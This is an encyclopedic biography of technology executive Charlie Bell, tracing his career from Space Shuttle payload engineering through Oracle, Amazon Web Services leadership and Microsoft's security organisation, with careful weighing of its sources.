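# Charlie Bell's career: Space Shuttle engineer, Amazon Web Services leader, Microsoft security chief

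## From Space Shuttle payloads to Amazon's infrastructure, 1979–2006

Charlie Bell is an American software engineer and technology executive. He began his career in 1979 as a programmer on NASA's Space Shuttle, later worked at Amazon for 23 years, and led Microsoft's security organisation from 2021 to February 2026. He is known mostly for his work as a senior engineering leader for about 15 years at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power, storage and other services over the internet.

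The table below lists Bell's posts. Its entries for the years before Amazon follow his biography in CVPR's *Program Overview* (2020), the programme of a computer vision conference where he spoke. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced the latest change in a memo to employees, *Updates in two of our core priorities* (2026).

| Years | Where | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1984 | Space Shuttle programme | Developer of payload layout software |
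| 1984–1989 | Space Shuttle programme | Flight interface engineer |
| 1989–1996 | Oracle | Developer, then manager, in field services |
| 1996–March 1998 | Server Technologies Group | Founder or co-founder, and chief executive |
| March 1998–2006 | Amazon | Customer service applications, then infrastructure |
| 2006–2021 | AWS | Engineering, operations and product management |
| 2021–February 2026 | Microsoft | Head of the security organisation |
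| Since February 2026 | Microsoft | Individual contributor working on engineering quality |

AWS sells cloud computing. A company that needs a hundred servers for a week can rent them over the internet and pay for what it uses, instead of buying and setting up its own machines. When AWS started, many analysts and businesspeople dismissed the idea of selling computing power to other firms this way, according to Fortune (2021).

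The last row of the table depends on the difference between two senior roles, individual contributor and organisation leader. An individual contributor does technical work directly and does not manage an organisation. An organisation leader works mainly through other people, by hiring them, setting their priorities and answering for their results. Nadella wrote that Bell wanted to move from organisation leader to individual contributor. Bell had made the opposite move at Oracle in the 1990s, without much enthusiasm.

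Bell worked at Amazon for 23 years, from 1998 to 2021, spending about eight years on the retail side and 15 at AWS. He moved to AWS in 2006 from a job leading the software and systems infrastructure of Amazon.com, according to CRN's *Longtime AWS Vet Charlie Bell Departing Amid Leadership Changes*. That date matches Bell's description of his time at AWS, reported by GeekWire in 2020, as "14 years of pure fun". Press accounts sometimes combine the two periods. Becker's Hospital Review, for example, reported that he spent 23 years on the team that created AWS. The division is not exact, since some of the thinking behind AWS came out of infrastructure work that Bell was doing before 2006.

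### Fitting cargo into the Shuttle

Bell comes from Irvine, in southern California, and has a bachelor's degree in management information systems, a subject that combines business and computing. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, and Microsoft's company biography, *Charlie Bell*, name the university as California State University, Fullerton. CVPR has "University of California Fullerton", which must be a slip, because the University of California is a separate system with no campus at Fullerton.

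Bell's first job was to write minicomputer software that calculated the best layout of payloads (items of cargo) for a Space Shuttle flight. He did not write the software that controlled the spacecraft. The Shuttle carried satellites and other cargo into orbit in a long bay behind the crew cabin, and one flight could take several payloads, often with different owners and needs.

Bell described the problem in a 2023 podcast interview, The CyberWire's *Microsoft EVP Charlie Bell on the Future of Security*. Engineers had to strap each payload in securely but still be able to remove it. The payload needed electrical power, and signal connections so that people could send it commands and read its condition. To keep it from overheating in orbit, engineers had to work out how much heat it would receive and give off and how the vehicle would carry the excess away.

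Payloads on a Shuttle flight shared the spacecraft's power, cooling and electronic services, which have separate entries in the contents list of Rockwell International's *Space Shuttle System Summary* (1980). Power or cooling used by one satellite was unavailable to the others, so an arrangement could suit each payload separately and still fail for the flight as a whole. *Space Shuttle Integration*, an engineering handbook chapter by DeVault, Smith and colleagues, defines the task in the same terms. All the payloads on a flight must be compatible with one another in "form, fit, and function", and the flight design and crew activities must stay within the Shuttle programme's capabilities.

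In 1984 Bell left programming for project engineering. By his own account, he had begun to think about a change because the people around him were building spacecraft while he wrote software. A colleague, a flight interface engineer, suggested that Bell do the same job, but Bell said he couldn't. The colleague evidently spoke to their manager, because at Bell's next meeting with the manager he learned that he was now the flight interface engineer for "61 Baker", mission STS-61-B. The story rests on Bell's recollection alone, although CVPR supports the year and the mission.

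In the new job, Bell dealt with the same questions about fastening, power, signal and heat, but for the actual hardware of one flight. According to CVPR, he managed the payload complement (the full set of cargo) of STS-61-B, which flew on the Shuttle Atlantis over Thanksgiving 1985. The crew included Charles Walker, whom Kennedy Space Center's *Charles “Charlie” Walker* lists as a payload specialist, a crew member who flies to work with a particular payload. Bell spent the mission at a console in the Johnson Space Center in Houston. He has described this as the unglamorous engineering position, where problems are sent for a quick answer. Neither he nor the conference biography mentions a particular fault that he had to solve, so there is little evidence of how well he did the job.

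Bell's other assignment was STS-31, the mission to deploy the Hubble Space Telescope. CVPR states that he "owned" it, but his part must have been in the preparation, because he joined Oracle in 1989 and the telescope was launched in 1990. The launch date appears in WestExec's *Major General Charlie Bolden, USMC (Ret.)*, a biography of the mission's pilot.

The Challenger accident caused the delay. In January 1986, less than two months after STS-61-B, the Shuttle broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven, and NASA stopped flying for more than two and a half years. Bell recalls that the programme had been planning to build up to 40 flights a year, and that the accident changed the whole view of how to run it. With no flights to support, he began his second career by experimenting with database software, which stores structured records that many people and programs can search and update.

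Bell's employer during these ten years is less certain than the usual biographies suggest. GeekWire names Boeing. Marzouk's *AWS senior exec Charlie Bell departs the company after 23 years* also names Boeing, relying on Bell's LinkedIn profile, and gives the dates as 1979 to 1989. CVPR names no company. Bell's own description fits Rockwell International better. He called his workplace "a rocket factory" where people were building space shuttles, and Rockwell built the Shuttle orbiters as NASA's prime contractor. Rockwell's space division was in Downey, within commuting distance of Fullerton and Irvine, and it already had a director of payload integration when it produced the *Shuttle Payload Interface Verification Equipment Study* (1976).

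Boeing bought Rockwell's space business in 1996, so a former Rockwell engineer might well list Boeing as the employer on a profile. Bell also attributes his later work with Boeing, as an Oracle employee, to his "aerospace background", an odd phrase to use if he had once worked for Boeing. Rockwell is therefore the more likely employer, but this is an inference that none of the biographies makes.

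### Seven years at Oracle

Bell joined the field services team at Oracle, which sells database software to large organisations. Members of the team go to customers and build working systems on top of the software. He stayed for seven years and, because of his Shuttle experience, spent much of that time with Boeing.

Bell has summarised one project, for Boeing's electrical organisation, as putting a database under the diagrams. An ordinary wiring diagram is only a picture, so if a component changes, someone has to find and correct every drawing that includes it. If the parts of the diagram correspond to database records, engineers can search for the component and make the change once. Bell wrote much of the code himself, in the programming language C. The work also brought him to the Pacific Northwest, where he later joined Amazon and then Microsoft.

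Bell became a manager at Oracle. He told The CyberWire that he "got tricked into" it: somebody suggested he try management, and he agreed without much wanting to. He then found that he could have more impact as a manager than alone. No colleague's account of this is on record, but CVPR establishes that by the time he left Oracle he had managed numerous teams and projects for transactional systems. These systems record events such as orders and payments, and each event must either go through completely or leave no trace. Internet shops need this kind of software to avoid errors such as a payment without an order.

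### A company of twelve

In 1996, when businesses were starting to sell over the internet, Bell left Oracle to set up Server Technologies Group, which built software to handle online commercial transactions. SiliconANGLE's *Pioneering AWS Senior Vice President Charlie Bell joins Microsoft* (2021) quotes a 2018 interview in which Bell called the product a marketplace platform.

Most accounts, including those of Microsoft and CRN, call Bell the company's founder, but his CVPR conference biography calls him a co-founder. The biography dates from his time at Amazon and is the more detailed account, which gives its wording some weight. It does not name a partner, though Bell himself tends to say "we" when he talks about the company. "Co-founder" is perhaps the safer term, but the evidence is inconclusive. Bell said in 2018 that he was the company's chief executive.

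The company had customers but no outside investors. To bring in cash, one of its engineers worked as a consultant for Amazon, another young firm across Lake Washington, then known mostly for selling books. After a couple of years Bell needed the engineer back and went to talk to Amazon's chief information officer. The conversation ended with Amazon buying the company. Bell does not name the executive, but it was probably Rick Dalzell, who held the post by July 1998 (Nicholls, 1998, *Amazon.com Selects Sun's Starfire Server, StorEdge Arrays*).

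Twelve people moved to Amazon in March 1998 in a deal Bell has called "a teeny little acquisition" and an acquihire, meaning the purchase of a company in order to employ its staff. In his view, Amazon wanted people who knew Oracle because it used a lot of Oracle software. CVPR gives a more romantic account, in which the team "fell in love" with the small company across the lake and closed its own business to join. That account is compatible with Bell's but doesn't explain why Amazon would pay for the acquisition.

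Amazon's early history offers some indirect support for his explanation. According to ACM Queue, the company's website began as a single large application connected to a database, and until 2001 Amazon tried to cope with growth mainly by making its databases hold more items, customers and orders. A dozen people with Oracle database experience would have been useful to the company, whatever became of the software they had been writing.

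### "The worst job in any company"

Bell joined Amazon as a director, according to NBC Bay Area. He was first responsible for customer service applications. After a few months the chief information officer asked him to run infrastructure, which covers the data centres, networks, servers and operating systems that all the other software depends on. Bell remembers thinking that this was the worst job in any company, but that at Amazon it would probably be fun, so he took it. His background was in databases and applications, and he learned about networks and data centres on the job.

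The experience of David Yanacek, another Amazon engineer, helps explain the job's reputation. When he worked on the retail site, before moving to AWS, he had to estimate how many physical web servers Amazon would need for its busiest season. Staff then had to install and wire the machines before the customers arrived. Too low an estimate put sales at risk, and too high an estimate left equipment idle. Yanacek told Stack Overflow (2026) that the calculation was "extremely stressful with nearly no reward".

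It is unclear exactly which parts of Amazon's infrastructure Bell ran, and when. CVPR lists him as director and later vice president of infrastructure, followed by several other executive posts. Amazon's best-documented infrastructure project of the period was its move to Linux, a free operating system. Amazon switched its web servers in 2000 and its remaining application servers in 2001, according to ADTmag's *At LinuxWorld Expo*, and eWEEK reported that the main reasons were cost and flexibility. In both publications, however, Tom Killalea, identified as vice president of infrastructure, explains the project. Bell may have moved to another post by then, or the two may have shared responsibility for infrastructure, but these sources don't support crediting him with the change.

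Bell has described a problem he saw in this job in two ways. In 2018 he said that Amazon's software teams were moving fast but were delayed because they had to get their servers from his organisation. "I was the bottleneck," he said. In 2023 he said that developers throughout the company had to deal with infrastructure before they could get on with their own products, and that they were all doing it in much the same way, duplicating work other teams had already done.

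Bell and his colleagues wanted to automate requests for servers. A team's program would request a server from the infrastructure, and other software would find one, assign it and return it ready for use. Nobody in Bell's organisation would have to approve or carry out each request, and the teams would no longer each need their own way of doing the same thing. Hiring more people to hand out servers would have shortened the queue but would not have removed this duplicated work. Bell says that they began designing the system from "a clean sheet of paper".

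John Furrier, who conducted the 2018 interview, overstated the case when he called this the origin of AWS. Bell was well placed to see the problem, and his testimony is good evidence that it existed, but he was looking back after AWS had become a great success, and other people at Amazon had noticed the same problem. CloudZero, a software company that interviewed the former Amazon engineering leader Matt Round, quotes Killalea's memory of Round complaining loudly about how hard it was to get anything done, and adds that no one person was responsible for the cloud. Marzouk credits the founding of AWS, in 2002, to Andy Jassy, who later led it. Yanacek says Amazon's teams had built tools to run their own systems and realised that they could build them for everybody else too.

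Bell moved across to AWS in 2006, the year in which it began renting storage and servers to outside customers.

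## Running engineering and operations at Amazon Web Services, 2006–2021

From 2006, Bell managed product definition, pricing, profit and loss, software development and service operations at AWS, according to CRN. His later title was senior vice president of utility computing, a term that compares computing power with metered supplies such as electricity and water.

Bell long reported to Andy Jassy, the head of AWS, and oversaw the teams working on its main software services, according to Bass and Day's *Microsoft recruits veteran Amazon cloud executive Charlie Bell*. Other executives ran other large parts of the business. Adam Selipsky ran sales, marketing and support until 2016, and Peter DeSantis took charge of the data centres, servers and network in October of that year.

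Bell also belonged to the S-Team, the group of senior Amazon executives who meet regularly with the chief executive to discuss strategic decisions. It had about 26 members in 2021. Bell was less visible outside the company. Some of his colleagues became known through keynote speeches at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, but he did not give one, according to NBC Bay Area.

### From two services to more than a hundred

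AWS launched its Simple Storage Service (S3), which stores customers' files, on 14 March 2006, according to AWS's *Eight Years (And Counting) of Cloud Computing*. Amazon's *The deceptively simple origins of AWS* gives the launch price as 15 cents per gigabyte per month. The Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), which rents out servers, followed the same year. Bell counts these as the first two services. AWS had already begun a trial of a service for passing messages between programs, but he told The CyberWire that it was too small to count.

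By the late 2010s, AWS had more than 100 services. In 2025, IT Brew's *How AWS opened the floodgates for modern day cloud computing* put the number at more than 200. S3 held more than 100 trillion objects by March 2021, or roughly 13,000 for each person on Earth.

Revenue is harder to compare over the whole period, because Amazon did not report AWS's results separately until 2015. Sales in the spring of 2006, just after the launch of S3, must have been close to zero. *An email from Andy Jassy to AWS employees* gives a revenue run rate of $51 billion for the last quarter of 2020, 28% higher than a year earlier. A run rate is one quarter's revenue multiplied by four, so AWS took in about $12.75 billion that quarter. AWS produced 74% of Amazon's operating profit in 2021, according to Fortune (2022).

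Endicott's *Microsoft hires former Amazon 'S-team' executive that led AWS for 15 years* quotes the claim in Bell's LinkedIn profile that "Charlie grew the AWS business" from S3 and EC2 to a run rate above $50 billion. The amount is right, but the claim gives Bell too much credit. Jassy ran the whole business, Selipsky built up its sales, and DeSantis led the EC2 team through its launch. Bell was in charge of most of what AWS sold, and no revenue figure can separate his contribution from theirs.

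### Small teams that run what they build

As AWS added services, it became harder for any central group to understand all of them well enough to direct the work. AWS relied instead on small teams, each responsible for its own service, which Amazon calls "two-pizza teams". The name comes from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's rule that two pizzas should be enough to feed everyone in a meeting (Weinberger, *Amazon spins a giant roulette wheel every week*).

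The arrangement is often summarised as "you build it, you run it". According to The Pixel Pioneers' *How AWS deals with a major outage* (2025), a team decides what to build, which technologies to use and how to structure the service. In return, it must meet a target for uptime, the share of time that the service is working. Members take turns being on call to respond to alarms at any hour, and junior engineers join the rota after training. For a very serious incident, an automatic alert also goes to a senior engineer who leads the response, and a separate group coordinates the teams involved.

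That description was written after Bell left, but the main elements were in place while he was there. AWS teaching slides from 2017 include an on-call rotation, a readiness checklist and automated rollback, which returns a service to its previous version if a change goes wrong.

The same principle applied to individual changes. MaisonBisson's *Notes from "life of a code change to a tier 1 service"* summarises a 2017 talk by AWS's Andy Troutman. When an engineer proposed a change, a second engineer reviewed it, assuming it would fail and trying to work out why. Both were accountable if it did cause a failure. Teams commonly released a change in stages, sometimes testing it first on a small part of the service. Anybody could stop a release. Alarms were set to go off early, and when one did, software restored the earlier version.

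Making developers operate their own software gives them a strong interest in preventing faults, since they may have to get up at night to deal with them. It also means that the engineer responding to a fault already knows the code.

AWS sometimes divided responsibility for what customers saw as one product. Kevin Miller, the general manager of S3 and formerly Bell's technical adviser, gave the example of Glacier, a storage service for rarely needed data, in Last Week in AWS's 2021 podcast interview *S3*. Most customers use Glacier through S3, but AWS ran it as a separate business with its own general manager because archive storage required its own technical and staffing decisions.

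Ann Johnson, a Microsoft colleague, said when introducing Bell on The CyberWire's podcast that he led the creation of AWS's "decentralized engineering system". Bell was certainly in a position to shape it, but a host's introduction is weak evidence that he originated it, and Amazon's retail engineers were already running their own systems before AWS existed.

Decentralisation also made it harder for senior leaders to spot problems. If each team chose its own methods and monitored its own service, a problem could grow for weeks before anyone above the team heard of it.

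### The weekly operations meeting

AWS responded by bringing the teams together once a week and having some of them explain their figures in front of the others. *The Wheel*, a post on AWS's open source blog, gives the fullest description of the meeting, which lasts two hours and includes senior leaders, the general managers of all the services and many engineers. Before it, teams and then larger organisations hold their own smaller reviews, according to *Observability best practices at Amazon*, a talk by AWS staff.

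In the early days, AWS's leaders reviewed every service's figures each week. Eventually there were too many services for that, but AWS still wanted every team to be ready every week. A fixed schedule would have given teams less reason to study their figures when their turn was months away, so someone made a wheel like those at county fairs, with the services' names around it, to choose which would present.

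The meeting typically consists of fifteen-minute slots. In some, attendees closely examine a particular event, such as a recent failure. In most of the others, somebody spins the wheel to choose a team. That team shows its dashboard, the charts it uses to monitor its service, and explains how the service has been performing. Experienced operations leaders then ask questions.

An AWS manager described the questioning in *How AWS SDM Dive Deep (6)*. In front of several hundred colleagues, the presenter had to explain any drop in availability on the charts and say how any slowdown in the service had affected customers. The manager was shocked by how many executives took part and how deep their questions went.

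At most eight slots fit in two hours. If there are 100 services with one team each, and the wheel assigns every slot, a team has an 8% chance of presenting in any given week. If the leaders reserve two slots for particular events, the chance falls to 6%, so a team presents about three times a year. All 100 teams still have to prepare each week, although at least 92 of them will not present.

Much of the wheel's purpose is to make every team prepare, including those it doesn't pick. AWS's guidance to customers, *Hold operational review meetings for data transparency*, argues likewise that teams arrive prepared because the wheel can pick any of them. To be ready for a question about a jump in errors, a manager has to notice the jump, and can then start fixing it even if the wheel picks another team.

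An ordinary wheel picks teams unevenly. If each team had an 8% chance of being picked each week, about 11 in 100 would go half a year without presenting, while some would be picked two weeks in a row. The physical wheel also ran out of room for new services. AWS replaced it with software and later released version 1.4 for anyone to use. This version is less likely to pick a team that has presented recently. The weighting has to be moderate, because otherwise a team could be sure of a few weeks off after presenting, as it would be on a roster.

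None of these accounts names Bell or measures the meeting's effect on failures. Miller, who presented the software wheel at re:Invent with his colleague David Lubell, had earlier worked as Bell's adviser. This connects Bell's office to the meeting but does not establish who designed or led it. The meeting is best described as a practice of the organisation that Bell helped to lead. AWS continued its weekly reviews after Bell left, as speakers explained in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

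The Information's *A Former Amazonian Hits Bumps in Push to Make Microsoft More Secure* reported that Bell had earned a reputation at AWS for his ability to "bulldoze" through departmental politics and technical problems to get projects finished. AWS was organised into independent teams, and such teams can block one another. A senior leader willing to overrule them would have been useful when a project needed several to cooperate.

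### The S3 outage of February 2017

On 28 February 2017, S3 failed in northern Virginia, one of AWS's data centre regions. The failure lasted about four hours and affected thousands of internet services, according to a news broadcast replayed in the podcast Fork Around And Find Out.

The outage began during routine work on an AWS billing system problem that was not urgent enough to call anyone in outside working hours. An engineer entered a command to remove a few servers from S3's index, which records where each stored object is, but mistyped it and removed many more, according to grokdatum's *S3 & Object Storage*. Without the index, S3 could not find its customers' data. Other AWS services that relied on S3 also failed, as did the dashboard on which AWS reported the condition of its services.

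The outage exposed a limit to making each team responsible for its own service. Even if a team ran its software perfectly, its service could fail because it depended on S3, which the team did not control.

AWS published an explanation and a list of changes. It altered the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take part of the system below its minimum required capacity. It also brought forward work to split the index into smaller sections, which would limit the damage from a failure and speed up recovery. It changed the status dashboard's controls to run in several regions.

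All these measures dealt with the system and its tools. People will mistype commands again, and a tool that rejects dangerous commands protects against future mistakes too. Amazon's procedure for learning from failures, called Correction of Error, has the same purpose. Engineers ask why a failure happened, then why that cause was present, and continue until they reach something they can change. Amazon says the procedure is more than two decades old and applies it even to incidents that did not affect customers. AWS had also published accounts of failures before 2017. Willison (2008), in *Amazon S3 Availability Event*, called its account of a July 2008 S3 failure "honest and informative", while making fun of its language.

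The S3 team later made a larger change, which Miller described in his podcast interview. In the original design, a customer who replaced a file and immediately asked for it back might briefly receive the old version. Since December 2020, S3 has always returned the latest one. The work took several years. Besides ordinary testing, specialists checked the method with mathematical proofs, simulated billions of combinations of messages and updates, and found some obscure faults. Customers paid nothing extra and did not have to rewrite their programs.

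S3 was one of the services under Bell, so he shared responsibility for the outage and for the later improvements. These accounts do not make clear what he personally did about either.

### The succession and Bell's departure

In January 2021, by Bell's account, Bezos told him and Jassy that he would step down as Amazon's chief executive. Bell has called the news "a huge shock". Jassy was to succeed Bezos, so AWS needed a new chief executive. Several news organisations described Bell as a candidate, and CRN's *Former 23-Year AWS Vet Charlie Bell Snags Microsoft Job* called him a "prime candidate".

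Amazon told employees on 23 March that it had chosen Selipsky, according to *Amazon names new cloud unit chief after Jassy is promoted to CEO* (Day, 2021). Selipsky had left AWS in 2016 to run Tableau, a data analysis software company. In an email to staff, Jassy praised Selipsky's judgment and experience as a chief executive, and noted that he already knew AWS's culture. Selipsky took over on 5 July.

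Jassy gave another reason in a 2024 message to employees. He wrote that several leaders inside AWS could have run it in the long term, but would benefit from a few more years under "a more seasoned CEO". He did not say whether he had Bell in mind, but the description fits a younger executive better than someone in his sixties who had already spent 23 years at Amazon.

Bell left in August 2021, and DeSantis took over utility computing. In a farewell email to staff, Selipsky wrote, without giving examples, that Bell had been "instrumental in so many of the most important initiatives at Amazon" that it would be impossible to list them all.

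The timing suggested that Bell left because he had been passed over. CRN said only that it was unclear whether the two events were connected. Channel Futures' *Ex-AWS Exec Charlie Bell Officially on Board at Microsoft, with a Hitch* argued that "something must have happened behind the scenes", but offered no evidence beyond Bell's long service.

In Microsoft's transcript *Deutsche Bank Technology Conference* (2023), Bell said that he was enjoying his work and could have stayed at AWS. But at his age, if he was going to do something new, he had to do it then. He was drawn to security because he had watched AWS's customers struggle with it and saw the problem getting worse.

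In Microsoft's *Barclays Global Tech Conference* (2024), Bell said he had considered working on security at Amazon but decided that AWS was in the wrong part of the industry. AWS supplied infrastructure, while much of the problem lay in the software people use every day and the systems that check who they are, both areas where Microsoft was strong.

Bell does not mention the chief executive's job in either conversation. Both took place after he had joined Microsoft, when it would have been awkward to say that he had left Amazon in disappointment. Still, he has told much the same story since 2022, and he says he began thinking about leaving in January 2021, two months before Amazon announced Selipsky's appointment. If that date is right, the appointment did not prompt him to consider leaving, though it may have made the decision easier. By the end of August he had moved to Microsoft.

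## Building Microsoft's security business, 2021–2026

Business Insider reported on 25 August 2021 that Bell, who had just left AWS, had joined Microsoft, and CNBC and The Information soon confirmed it, according to SiliconANGLE. His duties were unclear, and his initial place in human resources was odd for an engineer. According to CRN, The Information found him on an organisation chart as a corporate vice president who would report, at least at first, to Kathleen Hogan, the chief people officer.

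The arrangement was probably temporary, because Bell had signed a non-compete agreement with Amazon, and such agreements bar departing employees from working for a competitor for a set time. GeekWire, citing Business Insider's unnamed sources, reported that Amazon and Microsoft were negotiating the initial scope of Bell's job.

### The non-compete dispute

Microsoft announced the job on 15 September. Bell would be an executive vice president reporting to Nadella, according to CRN's *AWS Veteran Charlie Bell Takes Microsoft Cybersecurity Role*. He would lead a new engineering group called Security, Compliance, Identity, and Management. Nadella told employees that Bell would start only once Microsoft had settled the matter with Amazon.

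Washington state, where Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters, allows non-compete agreements, which are virtually unenforceable in California. A 2019 Washington law bars employers from enforcing them against anyone earning less than $100,000 a year, or for longer than 18 months, GeekWire reported. As a senior Amazon executive, Bell earned more than that threshold. If his agreement ran for the full 18 months, Amazon could have tried to keep him out of a competing job until about February 2023.

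Amazon had sued former executives who left for rivals such as Google. It had more to lose in a fight with Microsoft, because executives moved from Microsoft to Amazon more often than the reverse. Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, pointedly mentioned five who had recently gone to Amazon. An executive who had worked at both companies told GeekWire that an aggressive response from Amazon would be "mutually assured destruction", because Microsoft would retaliate the next time.

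The companies reached an agreement without going to court, and Bell started on 11 October 2021, according to GeekWire. Bloomberg (2021) described the dispute as being about the limits of his job. Microsoft's statement gave the start date but no terms, and Amazon declined to comment, so it is unclear whether Bell had to stay away from any part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. An agreement may have been easier to reach because a security job competed with AWS less directly than running Azure would have. In 2022 Microsoft narrowed its own use of non-compete clauses, which it told GeekWire was consistent with a broader reorganisation.

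### "Digital medievalism" and the first remit

In a LinkedIn post about the new job, Bell described the state of computer security as "digital medievalism", in which each organisation depends on the walls of its own castle and attackers can retreat to their own with whatever they steal. He wanted to replace this with "digital civilization", in which safety would be "an invariant, something that is always true". He added that people should be able to prove constantly that they were safe, which is a much higher standard than catching intruders quickly.

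He later described more modest aims. At a conference in October 2022, he told GeekWire that defenders should keep adding layers of protection until breaking through was no longer worth it to an attacker. His view of Microsoft's role, or at least how he described it, also changed. In the 2021 post he called Microsoft "the only company in a position to deliver this", but two years later he told The CyberWire that no single company would solve the problem and that "Microsoft isn't going to be the answer".

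The security organisation had 10,000 posts in early 2022, counting vacancies, or more than 5% of Microsoft's workforce, according to GeekWire. Microsoft formed it from existing groups. Three executives who had worked for Scott Guthrie, the head of cloud and AI, now reported to Bell:

- Bret Arsenault, the chief information security officer.
- Joy Chik, who ran identity, the technology for checking who is signing in and what they may use.
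- Bharat Shah, who ran cloud security.

Bell's organisation mainly developed security products and services for customers. It also included Arsenault, whose job as chief information security officer was to protect Microsoft's own systems and data. Security groups inside the product teams remained responsible for the core security of products such as Windows, and Bell did not manage the engineers who wrote most of Microsoft's software.

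### One view of the attacker

Bell's first large decision was to combine security groups from the Azure, Windows and Office businesses. He also combined Microsoft's lab for tracking state-backed hackers and criminal gangs with its security research units. John Lambert, who had long tracked hackers at Microsoft, took charge of both, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Looks to AI to Fight Hackers*, an interview published about a year after Microsoft hired Bell.

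Bell said he had put the research in one place because an attacker can come from any direction, so defenders need to see every direction at once. He called this having "one brain". Suppose an intruder sends a misleading email, steals a password and uses it to reach a cloud server. The email, identity and cloud teams may each see one slightly unusual event. A group with all three records has a better chance of recognising the attack.

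Bell applied the same reasoning to products. Many customers told him they used as many as 100 separate security tools, and he thought attackers exploited the gaps between them. He wanted Microsoft's products to protect customers' systems on AWS and Google's cloud as well as Azure, and to work on Apple computers and on phones. He had expected Nadella to be interested only in Azure, and Nadella's support for protecting rival clouds was one of the things that attracted him to the job.

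The policy also made commercial sense because it let Microsoft sell security to companies that rented servers from its competitors. However, a customer that replaces many tools with a single supplier's products has fewer gaps to worry about but takes on the risk of depending more heavily on that supplier. Bell said in 2023 that solving fragmentation did not require everyone to use one provider.

In 2022 Microsoft cut some of the organisation's open positions as it slowed hiring across the company. Bell told Bloomberg that nobody had lost a job and that he rather welcomed the pause. In his experience a small number of people could get a lot done, and the many recent recruits needed time to become productive.

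### Revenue and customers

Nadella told investors on an earnings call that Microsoft's security revenue had passed $15 billion in 2021, up nearly 45% in a year (Microsoft, 2022). Bell had started work less than three months before the year ended, so most of the growth came before he could have affected it. CRN's *Microsoft Says 15,000 Partners Are Driving Its $20 Billion Security Business* gives the figures for the years on either side. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Investing.com's transcript *Microsoft at Deutsche Bank's 2025 Technology Conference* (2025) and from the last earnings call of Bell's tenure (Microsoft, 2026).

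| Date of figure | Security revenue over the previous 12 months | Security customers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | $10 billion | 400,000 |
| January 2022 | More than $15 billion | More than 715,000 |
| January 2023 | More than $20 billion | 860,000 |
| August 2025 | "More than $20 billion" | Nearly 1.5 million |
| January 2026 | No figure | 1.6 million |

The customer numbers are only roughly comparable. CRN, for example, gives 650,000 for early 2022, lower than Nadella's figure at the time. Even so, the number of customers more than doubled between early 2022 and January 2026. By then, over a million were using at least four of Microsoft's security products or functions.

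Revenue after January 2023 is less certain. The "more than $20 billion" in the 2025 row comes from Investing.com's summary of the conference and may repeat the old milestone. Another article on the same site, *Microsoft: Why Its Security Business Rivals CrowdStrike and Palo Alto*, puts security revenue at about $37 billion for the financial year that ended in June 2025. The business would have had to grow by about 28% a year to reach that from $20 billion at the end of 2022. That is plausible, since it grew by about a third in 2022, but the $20 billion figure is more reliable because Microsoft announced it.

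Bell shared responsibility for these results with Vasu Jakkal, who ran the business side. At the 2025 conference, Jakkal said she set the strategy, business models and sales approach, and worked on products with "Charlie, our engineering leader". In the February 2026 memo announcing the end of Bell's tenure, Nadella credited him with building the security organisation. Hayete Gallot, who had held senior engineering and sales posts at Microsoft before moving to Google Cloud, took over the organisation.

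### Charging for protection

The growth in revenue drew the objection that Microsoft was selling protection against flaws in its own software. In January 2022 alone, it released fixes for nearly 120 flaws in Windows and other products, nine of them critical. Ryan Kalember, an executive at the security company Proofpoint, called Microsoft "the arsonist, the fire department, and the building inspector." Proofpoint competes with Microsoft, but independent critics made similar complaints.

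Wes Miller, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, objected to Microsoft putting advanced security features in its most expensive subscriptions. He told GeekWire that customers who could not afford them were "left out in the cold". Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft threat analyst, wrote that there should be no "security poverty line" for basic secure use of the company's products. He believed ransomware gangs, which lock up an organisation's data and demand payment, were exploiting this divide.

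On the January 2022 earnings call, Nadella was asked about the conflict and said that one of Microsoft's fundamental responsibilities was to build security into its products. He said the company charged for security because customers also used other suppliers' clouds and software, and Microsoft could protect all of it. This is a reasonable case for charging to protect a server on AWS, but it does not address Miller's complaint that customers who had already paid for Microsoft's software had to pay again to use it safely.

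Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, defended the subscriptions, saying they let companies choose between Microsoft's security products and other vendors'. He accepted that the line between included and paid features would probably move, and said Bell could help work out where it should go.

Bell himself was more combative. When Bloomberg put the objection to him, he replied that all software has vulnerabilities and that security professionals understand this. He compared the critics to spectators booing a gladiator who is fighting a lion, and said they should take a sword and shield and go down into the arena themselves. At the October 2022 conference he argued more calmly that security brings complexity, so a bank will want more security than a start-up that needs to change its product quickly.

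Both replies help explain why software has flaws and why customers need different amounts of protection, but not why customers should pay for protection made necessary by flaws in the supplier's own software. Bell's better answer was to make protection the default. According to a survey GeekWire cited, only 22% of users of Microsoft's main identity service in 2021 had strong authentication, which usually means confirming a sign-in with a second device, such as a phone. Bell said Microsoft had made this the default but had to enforce it carefully because a sudden change could stop customers' existing systems from working.

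The awkwardness continued. In January 2024, after Russian hackers had broken into executives' email, Nadella went straight from discussing the breach to promoting the security business, GeekWire reported. Two years later, Microsoft was adding its AI security assistant to E5, a premium subscription. This gave existing E5 customers more for their money but didn't help the people Miller was worried about.

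### The defenders' advantage

Bell was publicly optimistic about AI before he worked in security. In June 2020, while still at AWS, he gave the closing keynote at CVPR, the computer vision conference. He said that advances that improve human productivity benefit everyone and that machine learning would bring "a wonderful new era in human capability", according to IEEE Computer Society's *First-Ever CVPR Virtual Delivers World-Class Experience* (2020). By 2023 he was also stressing how technology could be misused, calling security "the mother of all problems" because almost anything technologists make can become a weapon.

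He still expected AI to help defenders more than attackers, and his argument had two steps. The first was that defenders have better data. A cloud company can record what normally happens across a very large number of accounts and machines. An intruder has to do something unusual to steal anything, and that activity differs from the normal record. Attackers have no equivalent record because they see only the outside of a system and the parts they have entered. When defenders spot a new technique in one place, they can also use what they learn to protect everybody else.

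The second step was to use the data. Security specialists tend to know one area, such as networks or email, and pass cases to each other while the attacker keeps moving. Bell thought AI could work across all the areas at once, fetch the relevant records and choose the next step "at machine speed". He also thought it would help with a shortage of staff, which he put at 3.5 million unfilled jobs. He went too far in saying that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's AI tool for programmers, could write "vulnerability-free code". An AI tool may well write safer code than a hurried programmer, but that doesn't guarantee the code has no flaws.

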